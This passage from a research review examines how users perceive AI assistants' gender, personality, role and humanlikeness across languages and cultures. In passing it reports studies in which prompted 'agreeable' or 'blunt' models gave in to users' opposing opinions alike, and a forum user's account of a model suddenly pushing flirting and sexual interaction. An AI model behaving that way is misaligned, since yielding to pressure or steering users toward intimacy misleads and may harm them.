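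The user's own gender had a smaller effect, if any. Women's and men's ratings were close for the instructions at the two ends of the scale, but women perceived the models as a little more masculine for the instructions in between. For the neutral instruction, this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). In Aumais's survey, women who perceived a gender also said "male" a little more often than men did (72% against 66%), but that difference wasn't significant.

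### Sports, relationships and the commute

Fadaei and colleagues also randomly assigned each chat a topic (sports, relationships or commuting) or no topic. Under masculine instructions, participants rated the models as most masculine when they talked about sports and least masculine when they talked about relationships. Chats about commuting and chats without a topic came in between. The order was broadly the same for all three models. The differences mostly disappeared towards the feminine end of the scale.

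This is better evidence for an effect of subject than Wong and Kim's videos, because the researchers assigned topic and style independently. It also suggests that subject matters most when the style is plain. If a model calls the user "sweetie", most people have already decided its gender, and the topic hardly matters. Short, plain messages contain fewer cues, so people may pay more attention to what the model knows and talks about. An ordinary assistant with no gender instruction is probably closer to the plain case, so its subject may have a fairly large influence.

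The model also influences how users interpret a topic. A model chatting about sport may bring up mixed martial arts or yoga, which participants interpreted very differently. The experiment can't show how much of the topic effect came from the model's choice of sport and how much came from participants who would have thought of a man whichever sport it was.

Some participants imagined much more than a gender. A non-binary participant described a partner given the neutral instruction as a "straight sixth grade soccer mom just no real attitude at all" and rated it slightly feminine. If a developer adjusts only masculinity and femininity, users can still imagine other details, such as age, hobbies and children.

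This creates a problem for general-purpose assistants, because people use them for many topics. The same person might ask an assistant to fix a formula and later talk to it about a breakup, and could perceive a man the first time and a woman the second. A developer could try to make the replies about the breakup sound less feminine, but if users associate femininity with warmth, the easiest way to do that is to make the replies colder, which someone going through a breakup is unlikely to want.

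### A lean or a belief

A person can choose "he" for ChatGPT in a survey without having a firm view of its gender. Aumais's survey is unusual because its seven-point scale measured how sure people were. Of those who perceived a gender, 41% were only "leaning" towards it, 30% said "probably" and 28% said "definitely". Only about 16% of all respondents said "definitely", which is close to the 13% of Americans in Verasight's survey who said they believed ChatGPT was male or female. Aumais's sample was self-selected, so the match may be partly luck, but both surveys suggest that firm beliefs are uncommon and that the large majorities in forced-choice studies consist mostly of people who lean only weakly.

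It isn't clear how experience with ChatGPT affects these leanings. Among respondents to Aumais's survey who perceived a gender, 61% of daily users said male, compared with 70% to 87% of people who used ChatGPT monthly or less. More frequent users were also somewhat surer of their answers, though the evidence for this was weak. Daily users may differ from others in many ways, so their lower figure doesn't show that using ChatGPT weakens the male default. Steeds, Seaborn and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Is ChatGPT Gender-Neutral?* and found that implicit stereotyping of ChatGPT persists over time and with experience. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since people could change what they say about ChatGPT's gender and keep the same implicit associations.

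However, implicit measures are hard to interpret. In *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender*, Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers measure the gender people perceive in machines. They point out that some indirect tools rely on stereotypes about humans, which may not transfer to machines, and that these tools don't directly show which gender, if any, a person perceives. If a user associates ChatGPT with competence, and competence with men, that doesn't necessarily mean the user perceives ChatGPT as a man.

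The review also found that a third of the studies manipulated an agent's gender without measuring what participants perceived. Without that measurement, a researcher who gives a chatbot a woman's name and finds no effect on trust can't tell whether gender made no difference or participants never thought of the chatbot as a woman. Seaborn and colleagues also warn that researchers can distort results by limiting the answers participants can give, for example with a forced choice.

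Perceived gender can clearly affect behaviour when a designer states it. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) gave AI agents gender labels and found that people exploited female-labelled agents and distrusted male-labelled ones more than they did humans with the same labels. But every participant in that study was told the agent's gender, and a weak lean may not have the same effect. A user who would call ChatGPT "male" only if a survey forced them to choose may treat it no differently from one who would pick "female", and earlier research has often failed to find gender stereotyping in text-only chat.

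When users lean only weakly toward seeing an assistant as one gender, that impression should be easy to change. Aumais suggests this, citing the effect of a voice, and in Fadaei and colleagues' experiment a single step from "neither" to "slightly feminine" moved the average rating across the midpoint. But participants disagreed about as much after that step as before it, with standard deviations of 1.34 and 1.30, and at least half of the ratings for the "slightly feminine" models were still neutral or masculine.

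## Personality and social role, intended and perceived

Developers often don't specify a text assistant's gender, but they do specify its personality, and they give it a role by calling it an assistant. Users therefore have a definite personality and role to recognise. If design determines what users perceive, most should find an assistant warm when it was designed to be, and few should treat it as a friend or a tutor.

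### Three ways to measure a chatbot's personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Openness means curiosity and creativity, conscientiousness means organisation and diligence, extraversion means sociability and energy, and agreeableness means cooperation and warmth. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and distress, though many researchers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability.

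Researchers can study a model's persona by giving the model a questionnaire written for people, observing how it behaves, or asking users to rate it after a conversation. Only users' ratings measure the perceived persona, but giving the model a questionnaire is quick and popular.

Personality tests used to work badly on language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Newer models can do better. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) prompted GPT-5 to be extroverted, and it scored the maximum of 5.00 for extroversion in all ten runs. When prompted to be introverted, it scored 1.27 on average. A model that agreed with every statement couldn't score 5.00, because some of the statements describe an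 introvert.

A model can answer personality questions consistently and still not behave as its answers suggest. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model gave its view on a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again alongside a user's opposing opinion. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but made almost no difference to how often they gave in to the user.

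Across all traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, one of the larger models, matched the human direction 82% of the time, so the weak match overall may be partly a weakness of smaller models.

The tasks also included a card gamble and a test of overconfidence, which differ from what users notice in a chat. Users will probably judge an assistant's agreeableness by its compliments and soft wording long before they learn whether it holds its position under pressure. A developer could therefore change the personality users perceive without changing the behavior they expect to come with it. For example, someone might choose a blunt assistant as an honest critic, then find that it gives in as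 easily as a friendly one.

### Which traits users recognise

Chatbots' scores on personality questionnaires match users' impressions most closely for agreeableness. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 GPT-4o chatbots with different personalities and gave each to a different person to use for one of five tasks. For agreeableness, the chatbot's questionnaire score correlated with the user's rating at 0.58. For the other four traits, the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.33. Squaring these correlations shows that the questionnaire could predict about a third of the variation in users' ratings of agreeableness, and between 4% and 11% for the other traits.

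One likely reason is that almost any reply can be kind or unkind, whereas a short chat gives a chatbot few chances to show that it is diligent or anxious. But each chatbot had only one user, so we can't know from the study whether a second user would have agreed with the first. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) reviews research on people in which ratings by others often predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, and several raters together predicted it better than one.

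The trait that users recognise best also affects how they judge the others. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a non-agreeable chatbot and then rated its personality:

| Perceived trait | Agreeable chatbot | Non-agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 5.00 | 2.38 |
| Emotional stability | 5.39 | 3.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.50 | 4.33 |

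The researchers set out to vary agreeableness, but readers also thought the agreeable chatbot was much calmer and somewhat more diligent. They also thought it was more intelligent and preferred it as a teammate. If a company designs a blunt assistant, users may think the assistant is careless and touchy too.

The study is also one of the few to show how much people disagree about the same text. Everyone who judged a given chatbot had read the same conversation, yet the standard deviations for conscientiousness were 1.16 and 1.42, about as large as the difference between the two chatbots' averages. Some of that spread probably comes from the imprecision of a short questionnaire, but the rest must come from differences between readers.

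Disagreement remains when AI models are the judges. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare several OpenAI chat models with GPT-4o. The two judges agreed much less on tone than on a feature a reader can count. Claude scored one of the models at 0.44 for making more confident statements than GPT-4o, while Gemini scored it at −0.12, but their scores for references to other sources never differed by more than 0.04.

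*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* relied on AI judges, whose scores for openness and neuroticism clearly rose when the prompt specified those traits. Prompting had less effect on scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness. This need not contradict the result from Zou and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Han and colleagues found that post-training had already made models describe themselves as more agreeable, so a prompt asking for more agreeableness may have little further effect, though users could still easily tell an agreeable chatbot from a disagreeable one.

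### The same prompt and different users

Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a subject such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5. A separate AI judge identified the intended personality in 47 of 50 test conversations, so the difference was visible in the text. Participants rated the two versions as about equally competent and trustworthy. The personality had a modest effect on perceived warmth, which they rated at 3.42 out of 5 for the extrovert and 3.03 for the introvert. The researchers didn't ask participants how extroverted the assistant was, so the study doesn't show whether they recognised the trait.

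The researchers also told the model which side to take. On average, participants found the supportive and critical versions equally warm. But they tended to rate a version that shared their own opinion as warmer, and they also trusted it more and thought it more competent. This effect doesn't show in the averages because the model's opinions improved some participants' impressions and worsened others'.

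*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) found that a moderate personality may be the safest choice. In the study, 150 people planned a day in New York with a version of GPT-4o whose Big Five traits were all low, all medium or all high. Participants thought the medium version was more intelligent and likeable than the other two, and more human-like than the low version.

But a moderate personality is also harder to produce. Before the experiment, Rahman and Desai gave the model questionnaires under all 243 combinations of low, medium and high traits. About 92% of the trait scores fell in the intended third of the scale, and every miss involved a trait set to medium. Developers who want an assistant that users perceive as neither masculine nor feminine have a similar problem, though Rahman and Desai's misses were in the model's answers rather than in users' ratings.

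Rahman and Desai also found that participants preferred a chatbot whose traits were closer to their own. But most people probably score nearer the middle than the extremes, so the medium chatbot would have been the closest match for many of them, and it is hard to tell whether they preferred it for its similarity or for its moderate traits. Eder and colleagues, however, found that introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. They suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. If so, letting users pick a personality in the settings might work better than assigning one that resembles them.

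### What people compare AI to

Calling an AI an "assistant" doesn't determine what role people give it. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from about 1,000 Americans a month, in 12 of the 16 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the metaphors into 20 categories, and "assistant" was the fourth largest.

| AI is like a... | Share of metaphors | Trend over the period |
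|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

Assistants, children, teachers and friends together made up only about 17% of the metaphors, partly because the survey asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, which invites people to describe a mechanism. Someone could reasonably answer "a search engine" and still ask ChatGPT for advice about a divorce. Metaphors also don't always mean what they seem to. One person compared AI to a "genius friend" without much emotional capacity, and another to the phone-a-friend lifeline in a television quiz, which is closer to a reference book than to a companion.

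The trends are more informative, because the question stayed the same. Over the period, human-like metaphors for AI became 34% more common, and the average warmth score rose by 41% while the competence score fell by 8%. Each month's sample contained different people, so the survey can't show whether individuals changed their minds or whether new products caused the shift. It also ended more than two years ago, when far fewer people had used a chatbot that could hold a long spoken conversation or remember the last one.

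Metaphors for AI also varied by demographic group. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but theirs implied less warmth and competence. People over 38 were more likely to call AI a friend, while younger adults more often called it a search engine, a mirror or a child. Non-white participants more often compared AI to a genie or a god, and trusted it more. So even if a company gives everyone the same assistant, its users already have different ideas of what it is.

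### Companions that began as tools

Some people regard a general-purpose chatbot as a romantic partner, the most striking departure from the assistant role. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) analyzes 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. Some members had held weddings with their companions and wore rings. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems came up in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, which people use specifically for companionship. However, Replika users have their own forum, which could explain much of the difference.

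Many members said they hadn't been looking for a relationship. One opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, then began adding emojis, "please" and "thank you", and later terms of endearment. Eventually they called it Edgar Bloom. Another spent months working on creative projects, poetry and problem-solving with a companion called Mac before the relationship became romantic.

Such accounts are less common in the data than the paper's summary suggests. Only 16.7% of all posts described how the relationship began, with 10.2% describing an unplanned start and 6.5% a deliberate one. The summary attributes all the unplanned starts to productivity-focused use, but in the detailed results only 6.6% of all posts described a start of that kind. The other unplanned starts came mostly from entertainment or curiosity. About four in ten of the posts that gave an origin therefore described a relationship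 that grew out of work or similar tasks.

Even that is uncertain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that members use stories of an "organic" beginning to present themselves as sensible people who happened to fall in love, so they have a reason to play down any earlier interest in a companion. The counts also came from an AI model's classification, and when the researchers repeated it with a second model, the results agreed only moderately.

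The forum is good evidence that some people form such relationships with a product sold as an assistant, and it shows how they describe them. It can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out people who, for example, wrote poetry with ChatGPT for months and felt nothing. The researchers saw only popular posts in a community that welcomes happy stories, so they probably missed people who became bored or were hurt and left. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, analysed 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities and found that only 45% were mainly about the writer's own relationship, although the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment.

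The forum is tiny compared with ordinary use. If each of its 27,000 members sent ChatGPT a hundred messages a day, the total would be 2.7 million, or about 0.3% of the one billion daily queries that Cheng and colleagues cite. Many more people could have AI companions, since most of them may never join a forum.

Data on what people type are a better guide. Rahman and Desai cite an OpenAI study in which practical guidance and information seeking made up 53.2% of all messages to ChatGPT. Emotional and companion use would fall mostly within the remaining 47%, but that isn't a strict upper limit, because someone who asks for practical guidance on a breakup may also want comfort.

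Pataranutaporn and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. The two findings needn't conflict, since they come from different collections of messages and the second most common use can still be a small share of the total. A user can also give the model a part in a sexual fiction without coming to think of it as a partner. Neither figure measures how many users see ChatGPT as a friend or lover.

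### How the task sets the role

A request gives both the user and the model a role. Someone who asks for help with fractions is acting as a pupil, which makes the model a tutor. Without any change by the developer, the same person can treat the model as a colleague by asking for comments on a draft contract, or as a confidant by describing an argument with their sister.

Lai and Tang's interviewees described different characters depending on what they used AI for, but their own personalities may explain some of the differences. Wong and Kim's comparison of a summary with emotional support is stronger evidence because they randomly assigned the videos, but it measured gender rather than role.

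The task also changes what the model writes. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, the traits a model showed depended partly on whether it was acting as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. Emotional conversations can cause persona drift, so a user who confides in a chatbot may see it as a confidant partly because it has started to write like one.

This explanation works better for a single conversation than for a long relationship. The user who worked with Mac on problem-solving and poetry carried a named character over from earlier tasks to later ones, rather than seeing it anew each time. For the same reason, counting messages can underestimate the importance of emotional use. Someone might send a chatbot ninety requests about spreadsheets and ten about loneliness, and think of it as a friend the whole time.

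A user can also give an assistant a different role without forgetting the one the developer intended. One member of the forum wrote that her companion had to "choose between his baseline identity as Claude" and being Aiden, her husband. She could describe the designed persona quite accurately but didn't regard it as the only one available.

### Do warmth and memory invite the role?

Defenders of the design view can reply that companies invite these relationships. An assistant that is always kind and remembers the user's bad week behaves much like a friend, whatever the company calls it.

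The evidence on warmth gives this modest support. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people found the extroverted model warmer than the introverted one and took slightly more turns with it (6.25 against 5.68). But the conversations were about public policy and lasted at most five minutes, so they are a poor test of whether warmth leads users to see an assistant as a friend. The researchers also didn't ask participants what role they had given the model.

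The evidence on memory comes mostly from what forum members discuss. Memory and continuity came up in 13.1% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, and customisation and personality features in 15.1%. One member, who had lost almost all of their chat history after a glitch, wrote of the companion Lior, "He has no memory left". Such posts show that memory helps to keep a relationship going, but not that it starts one, since people who already have a companion have the most reason to care whether it remembers them.

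Members also build continuity themselves. They keep logs of important conversations, and some ask the companion to describe its own style so that they can paste the description into custom instructions, which one member called preserving its "voice DNA". Another planned to have the companion generate random numbers for her mood, health and hunger, so that she would seem a little different each day. One guide advised members to tell the model when it sounds wrong and praise it when it sounds right, because with consistent feedback "it becomes yours". These users have done much of the design themselves by deliberately changing the model's output, so the persona they perceive is neither simply a projection nor the one the developer designed.

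Sometimes the invitation does seem to come from the product. One member reported that a model had suddenly begun pushing for flirting and sexual interactions. Others complained that an update had changed a companion's personality, a complaint that also contributed to the protests over GPT-4o. If users had imagined the whole character, an update should have made little difference to it.

A company could test the reply by randomly giving new users a warm or a plain assistant, with or without memory, and asking them several months later how they saw it. It would also need to record what they used the assistant for. If users came to see the warm assistant with memory as a friend mainly when they had brought it their personal problems, both the design and the task would have contributed, and the company would control only the design.

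## How language and culture change what is perceived

Most studies of the male default asked English speakers about an assistant that wrote in English. Speakers of English, Finnish and Turkish can say almost anything about themselves without revealing their gender. In many other languages, an assistant that says it was sure of something has to use a masculine or feminine form.

### Choosing a grammatical gender

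The table gives two short sentences in six languages, with the masculine form first where there are two.

| Language | "I was sure" | "I am glad" |
|---|---|---|
| English | I was sure | I am glad |
| Finnish | olin varma | olen iloinen |
| Turkish | emindim | memnunum |
| Spanish | estaba seguro / segura | estoy contento / contenta |
| Russian | ya byl uveren / ya byla uverena | ya rad / ya rada |
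| Hebrew | hayiti batuach / betucha | ani sameach / smecha |

Languages also differ in where speakers have to choose a gender. Spanish adjectives often change with the speaker's gender but ordinary verbs don't, so "I thought" (*pensé*) doesn't reveal it. In Russian, "I thought" has masculine and feminine forms but "I think" has only one form, and in Hebrew it is the other way around. An assistant will therefore soon reveal a gender if it describes what it has just done in Russian or gives its opinion in Hebrew.

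A developer who wants a genderless assistant in these languages has to pick a form anyway, get the model to avoid such sentences, or accept whichever form its training makes most likely.

Avoiding gendered forms works well enough for single sentences. In Russian, the assistant can say "I had no doubts" (*u menya ne bylo somneniy*), which is the same for male and female speakers. Apologies are harder because "I made a mistake" has a masculine form (*oshibsya*) and a feminine one (*oshiblas*). "A mistake occurred" has only one form, but it sounds as if nobody made the mistake. People in one older experiment liked a system more when it seemed sincere in accepting blame, so a Russian assistant that always avoids gender might sound evasive.

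The default grammatical gender is often masculine. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) explains that Polish masculine nouns can refer to men, mixed or unspecified groups and even women, while feminine nouns for people refer to women. A developer who hopes users will take the masculine as neutral may succeed with a noun such as "adviser", but is less likely to with "I did it". A Polish man says *zrobiłem* and a woman says *zrobiłam*, so users rarely hear the masculine form from anyone but a man.

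The same project proposes training models on examples of more inclusive Polish, such as paired masculine and feminine forms or the word *osoba* ("person"). This is useful when a model writes about other people, but an assistant that used both forms every time it wrote "I did it" would sound bureaucratic, and Polish has no standard non-binary forms yet.

### Which forms models use for themselves

There is very little evidence on this, and nobody seems to have counted the forms systematically. Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that a language model has no stable grammatical "I" and instead infers one from context, often by copying the user's forms or switching gender. But Dawidek's data are about how models split Polish words into pieces before processing them, and the article doesn't measure how often a model copies or switches.

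If Dawidek is right, an assistant may use feminine forms with a woman who writes the Polish *byłam* ("I was") and masculine forms with a man who writes *byłem*. The two users could then reasonably report different genders for the same assistant.

The topic of a conversation may also affect which grammatical gender a chatbot uses for itself. Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?* describes a conversation in Polish in which the writer asked for help choosing a cosmetic and ChatGPT referred to itself in the feminine. Asked why, it said that Polish often associates feminine forms with helping and advising, and that the masculine would suit neutral or technical subjects. This was only one conversation, and a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause.

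Still, the anecdote shows how a language can change where a stereotype comes from. An English speaker who thinks of ChatGPT as female because it is giving advice about skin cream has supplied the gender. In the Polish conversation, the gender was already in the reply, so a user who noticed wouldn't be projecting anything.

Older translation software had a similar problem. *Gender bias in ChatGPT* describes a 2012 test in which Google Translate turned English sentences into Hebrew. It used feminine forms for "I wash the dishes" and "I don't like math", and masculine forms for "I wash the car" and "I like math". The "I" in these sentences didn't refer to the software, so the test doesn't show how a current assistant refers to itself.

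A proper count would take little work. Researchers could put the same questions to several models in Polish, Russian and Hebrew, vary the topic and the gender of the user's own verbs, and count the masculine and feminine endings in the replies.

### Ten ways to say "I" in Japanese

Japanese verbs don't reveal the speaker's gender, but most of the language's many words for "I" suggest a particular sort of person. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024) tested how much this one word changes the way people perceive ChatGPT. They showed 201 people in Japan ten short videos of ChatGPT, each with a different word for "I". Each conversation covered Mount Fuji, sushi and a memory of the seaside. Participants could answer that the AI seemed feminine, masculine, a mixture or genderless.

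| Word for "I" | How participants generally perceived ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| *watashi*, written in kanji | Mixed or genderless, with some feminine answers |
| *watashi*, written in hiragana | More feminine, but still partly mixed |
| *atashi* | Feminine |
| *boku* or *ore* | Masculine |
| *atakushi* | Feminine, not young, formal |
| *uchi* | Feminine, young, rural, casual |
| *jibun* | Masculine, adult, formal |
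| *washi* | Masculine, older, casual |

The tenth word, *watakushi*, made ChatGPT seem formal and middle-aged but gave it no clear gender. The first two rows show the same word with the same pronunciation, written in kanji (characters that came from Chinese) and in hiragana (a phonetic script). Changing only the script made ChatGPT seem more feminine.

Telling ChatGPT which pronoun to use gave unusually good control for such a small change. It didn't always work as expected. *Ore* is supposed to be more masculine than *boku*, but participants didn't perceive it that way, and hardly anyone described any version as urban. Each participant also watched all ten videos, so many probably noticed the pronoun changing and guessed what the study was about. People who meet only one version might react less strongly.

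Participants who assigned a gender to the neutral option, the kanji *watashi*, mostly chose feminine, so it didn't produce a male default. Fujii and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's politeness may have brought feminine stereotypes to mind. They also point out that 121 of the 201 participants were women, who may have read their own gender into the AI. Either way, developers can't assume that Japanese users will lean the same way as English speakers. Japanese speakers can also leave out "I", so developers can easily avoid choosing a pronoun.

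### The gender of the word "chatbot"

Words for AI systems can have a grammatical gender. In German, the word for chatbot is masculine (*der Chatbot*) and the word for AI is feminine (*die KI*). A German speaker who calls ChatGPT *sie* ("she") may simply be matching the pronoun to *KI*.

The pronouns users choose for AI assistants are hard to compare between languages because some languages don't distinguish "he" from "she". Finnish and Turkish each use one word for both, and in spoken Mandarin "he", "she" and "it" sound the same. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) examined the pronouns that English speakers gave to voice assistants, but there seems to be no comparable study of chatbots across several languages.

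The best test of whether a noun's gender affects perception used pictures of robots. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023) first compared 41 German speakers with 41 people who spoke only English. The researchers showed both groups 15 robots, calling them "robotic systems", a neuter term in German. The groups gave similar ratings on a scale from 0 (male) to 100 (female).

In a second study, 111 Germans saw four robots under a feminine, masculine or neuter label, roughly "robotic machine", "robotic automaton" and "robotic system". The average ratings were 42.2, 43.7 and 43.6, so the label made no measurable difference. Participants also named each robot. They chose a male name 35 times out of 148 after reading the masculine label, compared with 24 times after the feminine label and 18 after the neuter one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p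 = 0.055).

Roesler and colleagues conclude in their abstract that masculine grammatical gender "tends to reinforce" the perception of neutral robots as male. This is a generous reading of the results. The test treated all the names as independent even though each person named four robots, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The labels also differ in meaning, and the neuter "system" may sound more abstract than the masculine "automaton". That would fit the finding that participants gave more functional names, such as "helper", to robots labelled "system" than to those labelled "automaton".

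The noun's grammatical gender probably matters even less for chatbots than for robots, because users see the assistant's sentences far more often than the word "chatbot". A Spanish-speaking assistant can call itself *una inteligencia artificial*, which is feminine, and then say it is *encantado* ("delighted"), which is masculine. Researchers have yet to test whether users notice the mismatch and which of the two they rely on.

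### The same model in ten countries

People who speak the same language can still differ in how human an assistant seems to them, so grammar is only part of the explanation. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions stopped it from claiming to be human.

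Study 1 took place between August and October 2024, with 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of the other countries. After about four minutes of conversation, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Nearly 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike, while 25% found it machinelike. Most also rated it as intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

The countries fell into two groups:

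| Countries | Average humanlike rating (1–5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil | 3.98 | 1.19 |
| United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea | 3.29 | 1.25 |

The 0.69-point difference is considerable, although the researchers identified the groups after seeing the results. The grouping doesn't follow any obvious rule of grammar. Indonesian has no grammatical gender and German has three, yet Indonesia is in the higher group and Germany is in the lower. Nigerians and Americans both participated in English but ended up in different groups.

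Age made a significant difference, but gender and previous use of AI did not. Going by the published coefficients, ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell.

The researchers also asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its understanding of their perspective and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, even though 75% had just rated the chatbot as conscious. As with perceived gender, a direct question can lead people to attribute a trait they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. An AI model sorted what participants mentioned into categories, and it matched human coders only moderately well, so those percentages are approximate.

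### What a more humanlike design changed

In Study 2, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's presentation and social behaviour for 2,400 people in six of the countries. The more humanlike presentation had a human emoji, a local name such as Alex, an informal tone and varying response times, while the plain one had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral manner. For social behaviour, one version showed warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions, while the other used a factual, task-oriented tone.

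Making both changes raised the chatbot's humanlike rating by 0.386 points. Changing only its presentation raised the rating by 0.204, and changing only its social behaviour raised it by 0.181. These sum to 0.385, so the two effects seem to have been additive, much as Abercrombie and colleagues would expect. The changes had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed, and people didn't trust it more. In a game with real money, participants entrusted about as many points to the most humanlike version as to the plainest one, though they sent the most humanlike version more messages.

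According to the abstract, the humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries". In the results section, however, the combined design had a significant effect on the humanlike rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Some versions with only one of the changes had effects that were close to zero or slightly negative in some countries.

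The design may still have worked in those three countries, because each version had only about 100 users per country. At that sample size, an effect as large as the overall one would reach significance only about 60% of the time. If the design had worked equally well in all six countries, one would expect about four significant results, and the researchers got three. Indians and Egyptians were also in the group that gave high ratings in Study 1, which may have left less room for an increase. This can't explain the result in Japan, where the ratings started lower.

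The clearest contrast is between Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who used more humanlike versions were more willing to use the chatbot again, reported trusting it more, and were more likely to see it as a potential friend. Japanese participants showed the opposite pattern on all three measures when the chatbot had a human presentation but no added warmth. One possible reason is that a name and an emoji lead users to expect a sociable character, so a purely factual one disappoints them. But the researchers describe the country results as exploratory. They plotted 108 estimates, from six outcomes, six countries and three versions, so about five could look significant by chance even if the design had no effect.

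### Companions, tools and the Mother River

Other studies more often find that East Asians are open to social machines. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) found that students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more, relative to talking to a human, than students with a European background did. They were also less uncomfortable with the idea of someone else bonding with a chatbot. Differences in anthropomorphism helped explain this. But participants only imagined these conversations, according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. Someone may like the idea of a chatbot friend and still find a real one wooden, which might partly explain why Japan differs so much in the ten-country study.

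Results for China are fairly consistent. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants anthropomorphised a service robot more than Americans did and thought it warmer, but no more competent. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about a million social media posts. Chinese users tended to discuss conversational agents as a source of enjoyment, while Americans discussed them more as useful tools. Chinese users also found agents with voices or bodies warmer and more competent than Americans did. Ge and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese respondents thought it more important to connect with AI, and less important to control it, than European Americans did.

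Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had planned to include China, but users there couldn't access the model. Their findings therefore don't conflict with those from China, and it may be a mistake to treat China, Japan and South Korea as a single culture.

Lai and Tang's interviews describe individual perceptions that such averages leave out. One participant connected the image of AI as a motherly guide with Chinese expressions such as "motherland" and "Mother River", a name for the Yellow River. Another decided to treat ChatGPT as male while she tried to understand a man she had a crush on, because "a guy understands a guy better". A gay student noticed that ChatGPT had picked up Chinese queer slang from his prompts, but he thought it was only swapping words without understanding them.

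Yet Lai and Tang's interviewees tended to see orderly advice as masculine and comfort as feminine, much as Wong and Kim found with ChatGPT videos in English. Culture may affect the particular figure users imagine more than it affects this stereotype. Lai and Tang interviewed only young people in China, though, so testing this would require asking the same questions elsewhere.

### Religion, exposure and rating scales

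The most popular explanation for cultural differences is animism, the belief that objects and natural things can have a spirit. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes the usual argument that animist traditions make people in countries such as Japan and South Korea more willing than Germans or Americans to believe a robot has a mental life.

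The ten-country study does not fit this explanation well. It grouped Japan and South Korea with Germany and the United States, while the higher group included Brazil, Mexico and Egypt, where most people are Christian or Muslim. Earlier findings about Japan were also inconsistent. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that most studies of Japanese participants found a negative attitude to robots on only one part of a standard questionnaire, and that part differed between studies.

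Animism could still affect how individuals perceive AI assistants. Studies such as the one on service robots find a difference between countries and then cite animism to explain it, but a country's religious history is weak evidence of what any one person there believes. A more convincing study would ask people about their beliefs and then check whether animists anthropomorphise a chatbot more than other people in the same country do.

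Exposure to technology is another possible explanation, which Folk and colleagues take partly from *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*. People in East Asia have had more contact with social chatbots and care robots, so they may be more comfortable with them. Folk and colleagues found that exposure could not fully account for the differences in attitudes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may instead make Japanese users harder to impress, because they expect more and notice anything inauthentic. If familiarity can explain both warmer and cooler reactions, it doesn't predict much unless we know which kind of exposure has which effect. Previous use of AI made no significant difference in the ten-country study, but that result doesn't cover other kinds of exposure, such as growing up watching robots on television.

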